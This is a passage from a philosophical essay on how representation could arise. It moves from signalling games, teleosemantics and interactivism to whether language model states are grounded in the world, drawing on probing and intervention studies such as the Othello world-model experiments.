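David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how people could agree on what words mean without already sharing a language. His players already had beliefs and preferences, so his version could not explain how representation begins. Brian Skyrms and others later replaced the players' reasoning with natural selection or trial and error. A trial-and-error learner in these games can be much simpler than a cat, and can be modelled with urns and coloured balls.

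In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. The smallest case, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls the atomic 2-game, has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and both players win if the act fits the state. The players can be two animals or two parts of one animal, such as an eye and a muscle.

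In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) give the sender one urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. A fair coin picks the state. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both return their balls to the urns they came from, and after a win each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. They add nothing after a loss.

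At first both balls in each urn are equally likely to be drawn, so the players win half the time and the signal carries 0 bits of information about the state. Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws 2. They win, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, while the receiver's urn for A holds two balls marked 2 and one marked 1. The probability of state 2 given signal A is now (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/7. The signal carries about 0.02 bits, and the players' chance of winning the next round is 37/72, or 51.4%.

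Each win makes the same combination more likely in future. Suppose one code has gained an equal lead in all four urns, so that each holds m balls that fit the code and one that does not. Let p = m/(m + 1). The players win if both draws fit the code or if neither does, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². The signal carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Balls in each urn (fitting the code, not fitting) | Information in the signal | Chance of winning |
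|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 3, 1 | 0.19 bits | 62.5% |
| 9, 1 | 0.53 bits | 82% |
| 99, 1 | 0.92 bits | 98% |
| in the limit | 1 bit | 100% |

Real runs are less even than this, but Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the proportion of rounds the players win still tends to 100% as the number of rounds grows. The players are equally likely to end up with "A for state 1, B for state 2" or the opposite code.

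This result is not obvious, because the players could conceivably get stuck. If the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, neither can do better by changing alone. Argiento and colleagues call this babbling, and their proof shows that it is unstable. Let x(1A) be the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, define x(1B), x(2A) and x(2B) in the same way, and let Q = x(1A)x(2B) − x(1B)x(2A). Q is zero when the signal does not depend on the state. Once chance has moved Q away from zero, reinforcement on average pushes it further in the same direction. After the first round described above, Q is (1/5 × 1/5) − (1/5 × 2/5) = −0.04, which slightly favours the code in which A goes with state 2.

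Players in a signalling game do not always succeed. If there are more than two states, or two that are not equally likely, the players may settle on a code in which one signal covers several states.

The game meets Non-Presupposition if "observing" a state means only that the state determines which urn the sender draws from. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), which analyses larger games, describes the same learning rule as suitable for individuals who remember their experience and aspire to a better payoff. The urn version requires no aspiration, and no memory beyond the balls in the urns.

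It is less clear whether the signals have Wu's three marks. Once the code is perfect, signal A carries one bit about the state and one bit about the act, so "state 1 obtains" and "perform act 1" are equally good translations, and the signal's target is indefinite. If the receiver used the same signal for several purposes, the first translation would be more plausible, because the state would be what its different acts had in common.

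The receiver's use of the signal raises the same doubt as Zoey's use of her brain state. The receiver's response to signal A depends on the balls in urn A, which are there because of A's past connection with a state of the world. The signal has the second mark if this history is enough to make the use content-sensitive, but not if content must make a difference at the moment of use.

Suppose that each urn holds nine balls that fit the code and one that does not. The sender then sends the wrong signal one time in ten, and the players usually lose when that happens. This counts as misrepresentation on the weak reading of the third mark, because reinforcement preserved the signal for its role in successful acts and the signal has now failed in that role. It does not count on the strong reading, because a loss leaves every urn unchanged. If players instead removed a ball after a loss, errors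 would change their later behaviour. Even then, the players would lose only because the game's designer decided that unmatched acts should count as losses. In an account of genesis, the standards of success have to come from the system itself or its history.

### Which histories give a state a function

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea bases the standard on what he calls task functions. A system has the task function of producing an outcome if it does so robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if a suitable process has stabilised this behaviour. Shea counts natural selection, learning from feedback, the behaviour's contribution to keeping the organism alive, and deliberate design as suitable processes. An internal state then represents a condition if its correspondence to that condition explains how the system performs its task.

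Imagine a small robot on a straight track with a charger in the middle. Its controller changes its own wiring at random and keeps a change if the robot's battery charges soon afterwards. Eventually the robot reaches the charger from any starting point, even if someone pushes it on the way. Inside the controller, a voltage now rises and falls with the distance to the charger, and the motor runs until the voltage reaches zero. On Shea's theory, the voltage represents the distance. If a wheel slips and the voltage reaches zero too early, the voltage misrepresents the distance, which explains why the robot stops short.

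The requirements exclude systems such as a marble in a bowl. The marble's behaviour is robust, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point. But earlier arrivals at the bottom don't help explain why it rolls there now, and nothing inside it varies with its distance from the bottom.

In the robot, the architecture that Wu says Shea takes for granted consists only of a component with a variable voltage and a motor that the voltage can affect. Both could exist before the robot learned anything, without the voltage representing anything. A critic who calls this architecture representational would have to call a great many other circuits representational too.

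Shea's theory also gives a better reason than Dretske's for counting the end of the process as representation. An engineer could explain each trip by following the currents, but that explanation wouldn't show what trips from the left and right have in common, or why the robot stops short when a wheel slips. "The voltage tracks the distance to the charger" covers all these cases. On this view, representation begins when explanations of that kind start to work, so the transition is not arbitrary. This largely meets Transition Intelligibility, though a sceptic may accept that the explanations are useful and still deny that the voltage is about anything.

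Landau and Keren point out that this theory matters for artificial systems because, if learning can stabilise functions, a system can represent without having evolved. Even an accidental duplicate of a person could then acquire contents by interacting with its surroundings. This leaves open whether a language model's training is the right kind of history.

### Errors that the system can detect

An observer can see that the voltage in Shea's robot was wrong, but the robot itself may never respond to the mistake as a mistake. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, regards this as the central defect of most theories of representation. He also made a charge of circularity that resembles Wu's. In *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995), he and Loren Terveen argued that most theories treat representations as encodings. In Morse code, three dots stand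 for the letter S only for people who already know what S is and have a rule that connects the two. An encoding therefore gets its content from something already represented, so if every mental representation were an encoding, the first ones would have had no source of content.

Bickhard's alternative, interactivism, starts with action. When a frog sees a small moving thing, its nervous system prepares for flicking out the tongue and for the internal state that usually follows, which swallowing produces. The frog carries on if that state occurs, and its nervous system can switch to another action if it doesn't. Being ready to flick presupposes that flicking will lead to swallowing in the current surroundings. This presupposition, which can be false, is the first, very thin representational content.

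The advantage of this proposal is that the frog can detect an error without comparing its state with the world. No animal could make that comparison, because it has access to the world only through its own states. The frog only has to be sensitive to the difference between two internal outcomes.

Bickhard can describe anticipation without violating Non-Presupposition, although the word suggests something that already has content. He can describe it as a physical arrangement in which one process prepares a second, and a third takes over if the second doesn't end in a certain state. No part of this arrangement has to be about flies. This also gives the non-representational reading of predictive processing a possible route to content, starting from predictions of the system's own next state.

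The harder question is whether a mismatch between two internal states is an error. A vending machine weighs each coin and returns any that don't match a stored value, but few people would say the machine has made an error when it returns a bent coin. Bickhard answers by connecting function to self-maintenance. A candle flame helps keep itself burning by melting wax and drawing in air, and an organism does far more, changing its activity as conditions change. Failed anticipations matter to the frog because too many of them will kill it. The vending machine's continued existence doesn't depend on its own activity in this way. This answer distinguishes the two cases, but it ties representation closely to life, so it will seem too narrow to anyone who thinks a machine could represent without needing to maintain itself.

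Even if the frog detects an error, its content may be only "flicking will work here". *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) proposes making contents more specific by basing them on an animal's ability to detect its own misrepresentations through prediction errors, and to represent the same thing more successfully afterwards. If Zoey runs to her dish, finds marbles, and over the following weeks stops responding to their sound, the direction of this change is a reason to think that her state was about food all along, rather than "food or marbles". As an account of genesis, the theory would have to describe the first prediction errors without calling them misrepresentations, perhaps in Bickhard's terms. It would also imply that the states of a frog that snaps at pebbles all its life and never changes have no content.

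### Content from shared practices

In 2015, Hutto and Satne asked nearly the same question as Wu. They argued that philosophers who try to naturalise content should aim to explain its natural origins, and that the main kinds of theory fail on their own but might succeed as a team. They took the team idea from John Haugeland, who compared philosophers of intentionality to baseball players at different bases.

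In this combination, theories of biological function explain how an animal's responses are directed at things in its surroundings, and theories about a community's practices explain truth and falsity. As in Hutto and Myin's version, members of the community need only directed minds, not contentful ones, to take part. Wu expects this kind of hybrid to fail unless each of its parts is free of cognition-side concepts.

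The parts do seem to be free of representations. Wu could say that directedness is already the first mark of representation, but Non-Presupposition forbids only states with all three marks, and Hutto and Satne's directed minds lack at least one of them, the possibility of being false.

It is less clear how the practices produce truth. A group of early humans might copy one another's calls and hit anyone who gives the snake call when there is no snake. Neither the copying nor the hitting requires a judgement that the call was false. But people also correct one another's table manners, and someone who uses the wrong fork hasn't said anything untrue. Something must distinguish the norms for calls from the norms for forks, and it can't be that calls are about snakes, since that is what the theory is meant to explain. One candidate is that other members of the group act on a call when only the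 caller has seen the situation, for instance by staying away from a path. A call would then be correct when it serves listeners who cannot see for themselves. This would make the account much like a signalling game with punishment added.

The proposal also places genesis much later than the other accounts do. On this view, a squirrel that returns to its buried nuts would be directed at them but would not represent where they are. Anyone who assumes that some animals represent will have to count this against the theory or decide that the squirrel represents in some weaker sense.

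### Sudden or gradual

In the signalling game, the information in the signal rises from zero to one bit through small changes, and no row of the table clearly marks the point at which the signal begins to represent. A theorist could choose the first win, since from then on one ball is in an urn because an earlier act succeeded. Representation would then have a sudden beginning, but not a very informative one, because the first win produces only 0.02 bits and later luck can still lead the players to the opposite code.

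Other ingredients also come in degrees. An organism can have one way of detecting oxygen or several, and a robot can reach its charger from a few starting points or from all of them. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes a test for intentionality that is explicitly a matter of degree. When a chameleon catches a fly, we can say that it wants to eat the fly and thinks that flicking its tongue will achieve this. We have little reason to keep talking this way if a single simple mechanism turns out to control the whole pattern, and good reason if thousands of different mechanisms produce behaviour that only the goal unifies, with many cases in between. In the discussion of his blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini similarly says that he sees no sharp boundary between cognitive capacities and others, although playing chess is clearly cognitive and photosynthesis clearly is not.

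The third mark could arrive gradually, though one might object that a state either can be false or cannot. A standard can come into force gradually even if each violation of it is clear-cut. In many households, people take off their shoes at the door. This may begin as one person's habit and end as a rule that guests can break, without there being a particular day on which it became a rule. For a while, there is no fact about whether a guest in shoes has broken a rule.

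Gradual change removes the demand for a single step at which something with no trace of representation becomes a full representer, but it does not by itself satisfy Transition Intelligibility. A critic who can't see why a perfect code should be about anything won't be helped by learning that the code improved slowly.

On some accounts, representation could still begin fairly suddenly. If it requires that a system detect its own errors, an animal might gain the missing ability in one generation, through a mutation that adds the first connection from a failed outcome to a change of behaviour. On the weak reading of misrepresentation, that animal's ancestors might already have been representing things for millions of years.

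The marks can therefore appear at different times, and a system could have one clearly, another to a small degree and the third not at all. Even someone who knew everything about such a system's workings and history might have no yes-or-no answer to whether genesis had occurred in it. They could still say which marks each of its states had, and to what extent.

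## Whether a model's states are about the world or only about text

Target-directedness, the first of Wu's marks, requires that a state stand for something, which for a language model could be a feature of text. According to Millière and Buckner, several lines of research suggest that models represent syntax. A model predicts the next word better if it tracks which noun is the subject, so pretraining favours states that do this, and such states may already be target-directed. The claim that some of a model's states are about things in the world, such as coconuts or capital cities, is much more controversial.

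### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model can't learn what words mean from text alone, however much it gets. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, and manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back praise that B often used, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

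The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey, such as getting someone to open a window.
2. A language model, which they define as a system that learns only by predicting strings, receives the expressions and never the intentions.
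3. Nobody can learn how two things are related from data about only one of them.

They illustrate the last premise with a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They think it would be absurd to ask this model for a program's output, because the code doesn't include what happens when a computer runs it. They concede that real code collections contain tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, but they reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

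Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots handle such requests far better, but they go through posttraining and so aren't language models in Bender and Koller's sense. Their better replies therefore don't refute the argument. Even if the argument is sound, though, it doesn't directly apply to the systems most people use.

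The third premise is doubtful, because text depends on the world. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a diarist records the weather correctly nine times in ten. Each entry then carries 0.53 bits of information about the weather. If a state inside a model matches the entry nine times in ten, and the model's errors are independent of the diarist's, the state matches the weather 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits about it. Some information is lost at each step, but a model trained only on the diary can still have states that covary with the rain.

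Covariation with rain is only natural information, so it doesn't show that the model represents rain. Bender and Koller don't show that the model can't represent rain, since their conclusion is about understanding language. To conclude from the octopus example that a model's states lack Wu's first mark, they would also need the premise that a state can be about coconuts only if the system has had some access to coconuts other than through words.

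### An indirect link and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reject that further premise. They begin with Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which concerned older programs such as SHRDLU. SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands, and its programmer decided what the symbol "block" referred to. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers), such as word embeddings. These vectors are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols because training shapes them, but they still seem to relate words only to other words. The vector grounding problem is to explain how these vectors could be about anything other than words.

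Researchers also use "grounding" for a representation's links to the senses, to other words, to what two speakers both take for granted, or to a body of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the grounding problem is about referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

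Their solution has two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a model that learns only from text could meet the informational condition. People see and handle coconuts and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. Most people also rely on long chains like this one, since they know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models, unlike animals, depend on such chains for everything.

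Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, points out that people often write about coconuts that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This would be a serious problem for the informational link if the model's state had to work like the cat Zoey's state, which indicated food in her dish at that moment. But text can carry plenty of information about lasting facts, such as where coconuts grow, and little about the writer's surroundings. The link is therefore more plausible for general facts than for particular situations.

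Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on posttraining to meet the selection condition. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Suppose the raters prefer accurate answers, and one of the language model's states helps it to name Warsaw as the capital of Poland. The state raises the score because Warsaw really is the capital. If the state persists through training for that reason, then on a teleosemantic view it has the function of carrying information about Poland, not just about the word "Poland".

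One objection is that posttraining may not change the states in question. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holds that posttraining controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations, and notes that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that selection may preserve something without altering it. If a town maintains its medieval wall because tourists like it, attracting tourists is now part of what the wall is for. But an old wall can also remain simply because nobody has knocked it down, and a state might likewise survive posttraining only because nothing in posttraining acted on it. To distinguish these cases, researchers could damage the state, repeat the posttraining, and see whether the state is repaired.

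Another objection is that raters can only reward what they believe to be accurate. If they all share a mistake, training will favour the mistake. One could therefore say that the model's states have the function of tracking raters' opinions, and that they track the facts only when the raters are right. The posttraining argument is more convincing when the score depends on something other than opinion. For example, developers now run the code that models write and reward code that passes its tests. Training then depends on what the code does when it runs, which Bender and Koller's Java learner had no information about, although the facts involved are only about programs.

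*Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* asks what is gained by showing that a model's states are grounded if this isn't evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand language. Showing grounding is still clearly useful for the question of genesis, because a grounded state is about something in the world, and a system can have such states long before it understands anything.

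### What next-token prediction selects for

In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that language models can't represent the objects people talk about, because they perform only linguistic tasks. As Millière and Buckner put it, next-token prediction doesn't seem to be the kind of objective that could give a state a function involving the world. Suppose a web page contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The loss for the last word is −ln P("Sydney"), and the update makes "Sydney" more likely in that context, but both would be calculated the same way if the sentence were true.

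Williams makes the same point by imagining that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks a model's training history determines which task it has. A base model, which has only been pretrained, has the task of predicting likely words, while posttraining with human feedback can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

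Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Butlin considers chatbots better candidates than base models for having states about the world. Butlin's reason is that chatbots may perform tasks that concern the non-linguistic world. They therefore disagree mainly about base models.

Even for base models, Butlin infers the functions of a system's parts too quickly from the task of the whole. A bookmaker who only wants to predict how people will bet may still study the horses, because the people betting do. Similarly, Williams suggests that a base model could first work out which city is really the capital, then predict a different answer if the prompt seems to come from someone who is bad at geography. But a bookmaker could also ignore the horses and study only past bets, and a model could map word patterns directly to other word patterns. The training objective doesn't determine which a model does.

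This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. They find it most plausible that prediction is enough in formally constrained domains, such as records of board games. The position on the board limits which moves can come next, so a model that tracks the board predicts the record better. Ordinary text is less closely tied to the facts, because people lie, joke, write novels and make mistakes. A model that learns to predict ordinary text therefore has to track what people say, and tracking the facts helps only to the extent that they influence what people say.

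### Cameras and robot bodies

On this account, a model's states can be about the world even if it has no camera or body, since text can provide the information and posttraining can provide the selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a camera or a body wouldn't be enough on its own. A model trained to predict whether a caption belongs with a picture puts pictures of dogs and the word "dog" close together in its vector space because they occur together in the training data. This could happen even if the model had learned only which patterns of pixels go with which words. Connecting a language model to a robot that converts its sentences into movements doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change what training selected the model's states for.

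Bender and Koller think a model could conceivably learn some meaning from text paired with perceptual data such as pictures, though they agree that photographs with no connection to the text would be useless. Coelho Mollo and Millière have good reason to say that a camera isn't enough in itself, but captioned pictures might still provide the right history. If a model can come to represent a game board because doing so helps it predict moves, it might also come to represent dogs because doing so helps it match captions to pictures.

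The distinction between having a body and having the right training has become more important now that some models are trained on a robot's bodily states and movements along with images and language. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent examples, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. They think that training selects at least some of these models' states because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in a certain way. Here the body does contribute to grounding, because it is part of the process that selects the states.

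### Maps in activation space

A city map represents the city partly by being arranged like it. Some philosophers think that mental states can represent in a similar way, through a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among the outside things they are paired with. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected, and on some models of navigation the rat uses this pattern to plan a short route before it sets off.

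However, such correspondences are easy to find. Ten different activation values can be paired with ten cities at different latitudes in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and in one of these pairings the values increase from south to north. The same values would fit ten popes arranged by date equally well. Williams therefore holds that a correspondence gives states content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

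Researchers who study language models can't choose the pairing so freely, since they have to pair the activations for "Oslo" with Oslo. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed existing models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, the names of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines. They trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, to predict each item's coordinates or date, then tested the probes on items not used to fit them. In the largest Llama 2 model, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in location for places around the world, which is far too much to be a coincidence, but less than 40% for places within New York City.

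Gurnee and Tegmark trained only the probes on their special dataset of places and events and left the language models unchanged. Williams describes the study as if they had trained the models on that dataset. The result is more interesting than this description suggests, because the models had acquired the information in ordinary training on text.

But the result leaves open whether the internal map is of the world or only of patterns in text. People write similar things about neighbouring cities, so text itself has a geographical pattern. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper in which Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh report that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Since Middle-earth doesn't exist, this pattern can only have come from what Tolkien wrote. A model could get its map of the real world from text in the same way, and its later processing might rely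 only on the map's match with patterns in text. The match with the Earth would then be a side effect. The same doubt applies to colour. As Williams recounts, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest but statistically significant match between three models' activations for colour words and a standard coordinate system for colours.

A correspondence can count as exploited only if the system responds to the relevant relations between its states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, for example, but no process in the brain responds to the difference. Williams cites work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as some evidence that language models do respond to such relations. They found that when a model has to name the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added this vector in a context where the model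 would otherwise have produced "China", the model tended to produce "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector can't be the whole explanation.

For a model's states to be about the world, their match with the world also has to explain why the model succeeds. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by shifting two models' activations for a place name towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the place's true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at identifying a city's country. Shifting them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

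Williams identifies two gaps in this evidence. Neither model had been through posttraining with human feedback, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by how probable the answers were, not by whether they were true. They also didn't compare how well the map matches the Earth with how well it matches patterns in text. Researchers could separate the two by using countries whose names probably occur more often with another city than with their capital, such as Australia with Sydney. They would adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then separately to fit the word patterns, and see which change improved performance more. Without this comparison, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the models use the map, but not that they use it because it matches the Earth.

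### Contents that match no human concept

A state could be about the world without matching any concept that people have. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because a model's training is so unlike a human life. Suppose researchers find a state that responds to Warsaw, Tokyo and Canberra, but also to Geneva and New York. Training may have kept the state because it helps to predict sentences about where diplomats meet. If so, researchers who assume that it represents capitals will wrongly count its responses to Geneva and New York as errors. Other states might have contents that no short phrase could capture.

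A probe trained on human labels can find only the contents that somebody thought to label, so a failure to find "capital city" in a model would not show that the model's states are about nothing. But appealing to strange contents makes it too easy to explain away every apparent error. If we say that a state is about whatever inputs produce it, the state can never be wrong, just as a "dog or horse in bad light" detector is never wrong about a horse on a dark evening. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible and help predict what happens when researchers change a state. By that standard, "places where diplomats meet" is a good candidate only if it explains why training kept the state, and predicts the effects of changing it, better than "capital city" does.

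### Contents that are definite for text but not for the world

In *What do Large Language Models Represent*, Ruyant treats language models as models in the scientific sense, which people use to learn about something else, as they use a city map. Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers have defined, and do not directly represent the world. This claim concerns what a whole model represents for its users, so it doesn't determine what the model's internal states represent within the model. Even so, some of those states might have a definite target in text but not in the world.

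Suppose A and B write about coconuts and mangoes in much the same way. The octopus has one state for the word "coconut" and another for "mango", and it never confuses the words. The two states have definite contents as representations of words. But if everything written about coconuts would also be true of mangoes, and vice versa, nothing the octopus does with the states determines which fruit each one is about. An interpreter could swap the two fruits and explain the octopus's success equally well.

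On one view, this wouldn't matter much. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a state's meaning comes from its role among a system's other states, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning this way. They point out that a concept such as "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although it refers to nothing. Such roles may well explain how the octopus connects "coconut" with "palm" and "milk". But Wu's first mark requires the state to stand for something, and a role that fits two fruits equally well doesn't determine which one the state stands for.

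The history of the messages does distinguish the fruits, because coconuts led A to write "coconut". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, however, the state must also have been useful because it carried information about coconuts in particular. In a large body of real text, the difference between the fruits often matters. For instance, coconuts have hard shells and float, and a recipe for mango chutney won't work with coconuts. The more such differences affect a model's success in training, the fewer alternative interpretations fit, so a state might gradually become more definitely about coconuts.

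Another interpretation, that the state is about what people say about coconuts, is harder to rule out. As long as what people say is true, a state that tracks it will behave like one that tracks the facts, so we can distinguish the two interpretations only where many people are wrong about coconuts.

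## Whether a model uses the content of its states

Wu's second mark, content-sensitive use, requires later processing to depend on what a state is about. A state could be about coconuts and still lack this mark because it has no effect on anything the model does. The same is true of states about words. Finding information in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show content-sensitive use.

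### Information that makes no difference

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a network that translates between English and French, and asks whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input. Suppose half the sentences are French, and one unit in the layer is active for three-quarters of the French sentences and none of the English ones. Let X be the language and Y the unit's activity. The initial uncertainty about the language, H(X), is 1 bit. If the unit is active, as it is for 3/8 of sentences, the sentence must be French and no uncertainty remains. If the unit is inactive, the sentence has a one in five chance of being French, which leaves −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore H(X|Y) = 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits, and the mutual information is I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 0.55 bits.

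Now suppose that all the unit's connections to the next layer have a weight of zero. The unit still carries 0.55 bits, and a probe could still read them, but the network would translate every sentence exactly the same way without it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the formation of an internal state, x → emb(x), from its use in producing an output, emb(x) → y. A probe tests only the first step. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if mental representation only requires carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. Under Wu's second mark, carrying information is not enough.

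A probe can also pick up the wrong information. Yetman describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but they did far worse on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes worse than guessing. They had probably learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

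### Criteria for use

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as grammatical number. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

Yetman builds on this proposal with four conditions. A state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

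- *Information*: R carries information about z, so that I(R,z) > 0.
- *Exploitability*: S can use this information, which means that its behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that fits what R is about.
- *Behaviour*: using the information enables S to behave robustly towards z, despite small changes in circumstances.
- *Role*: R is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

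Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. Yetman illustrates exploitability by contrasting a person who uses a map of Toronto to find her way with one who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent this for the person finding her way, because nothing she does has to do with ink.

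Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any place in the city to any other, not just how she made one trip. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because a representation's accuracy does not determine whether its use succeeds. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for someone who never leaves them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the criterion, as redundant for identifying beliefs. But a state that meets Yetman's four conditions may still lack Wu's third mark, so Yetman's conclusion that language models have representations uses the word in a weaker sense than Wu's.

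Yetman thinks a simple probe can test both whether a state carries information and whether the network can use it, reasoning that if a small linear probe can extract the information, so can a much larger network. The translation unit is a counterexample. The probe can read the unit because researchers connected the two, but the network's later layers have no working connection to it.

Interventions are a better test, as long as researchers look at how the behaviour changes and not just whether it does. If a model uses a state to identify nouns, removing that state should make the model worse at grammar. If the model instead starts to confuse dogs with horses, the researchers were wrong about the state's role.

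Even then, a result can mislead if two states are each enough to produce the same behaviour, because removing only one does not change the behaviour. Researchers can check for this by running the model repeatedly on the same input, removing each state separately and then both. A result can also mislead if one vehicle carries two contents, because an attempt to change one then disturbs the other. Harding proposes checking whether a probe for the second content still gives the same answers after the intervention.

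### A model that learned Othello

The best-studied case is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square, but if the middle disc were black, this row would no longer make the move legal.

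In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the model learned to predict the next one. It received no board, rules or information about colours. In new games, its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

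The model can't have done this by storing games. There are nearly two billion ways to play the first twelve moves, so 20 million games could include at most about 1% of them. Li and colleagues also trained a version only on games that didn't open with C5, which excluded a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this finding to a story about a crow that listens to a game and calls out legal moves. Its owner discovers that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The crow might not use the seeds to choose its calls, so someone would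 have to swap a seed and listen to what it calls next to find out.

Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square. They repeated this at each of the later layers, then looked at the model's predictions. If the middle disc in the example changes from white to black, the model should stop predicting the move that depended on it. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the model's most probable moves. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error, so one wrong move counts as two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, or about six wrong moves per hundred positions. Without the intervention, it averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board.

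In another 1,000 cases the altered board was one that no legal game can reach. The interventions worked at least as well, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without them.

Li and colleagues also tried simpler, linear probes, which misread at least 20% of the squares. They concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear form. They trained linear probes to sort the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, and accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. This makes sense because the model has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

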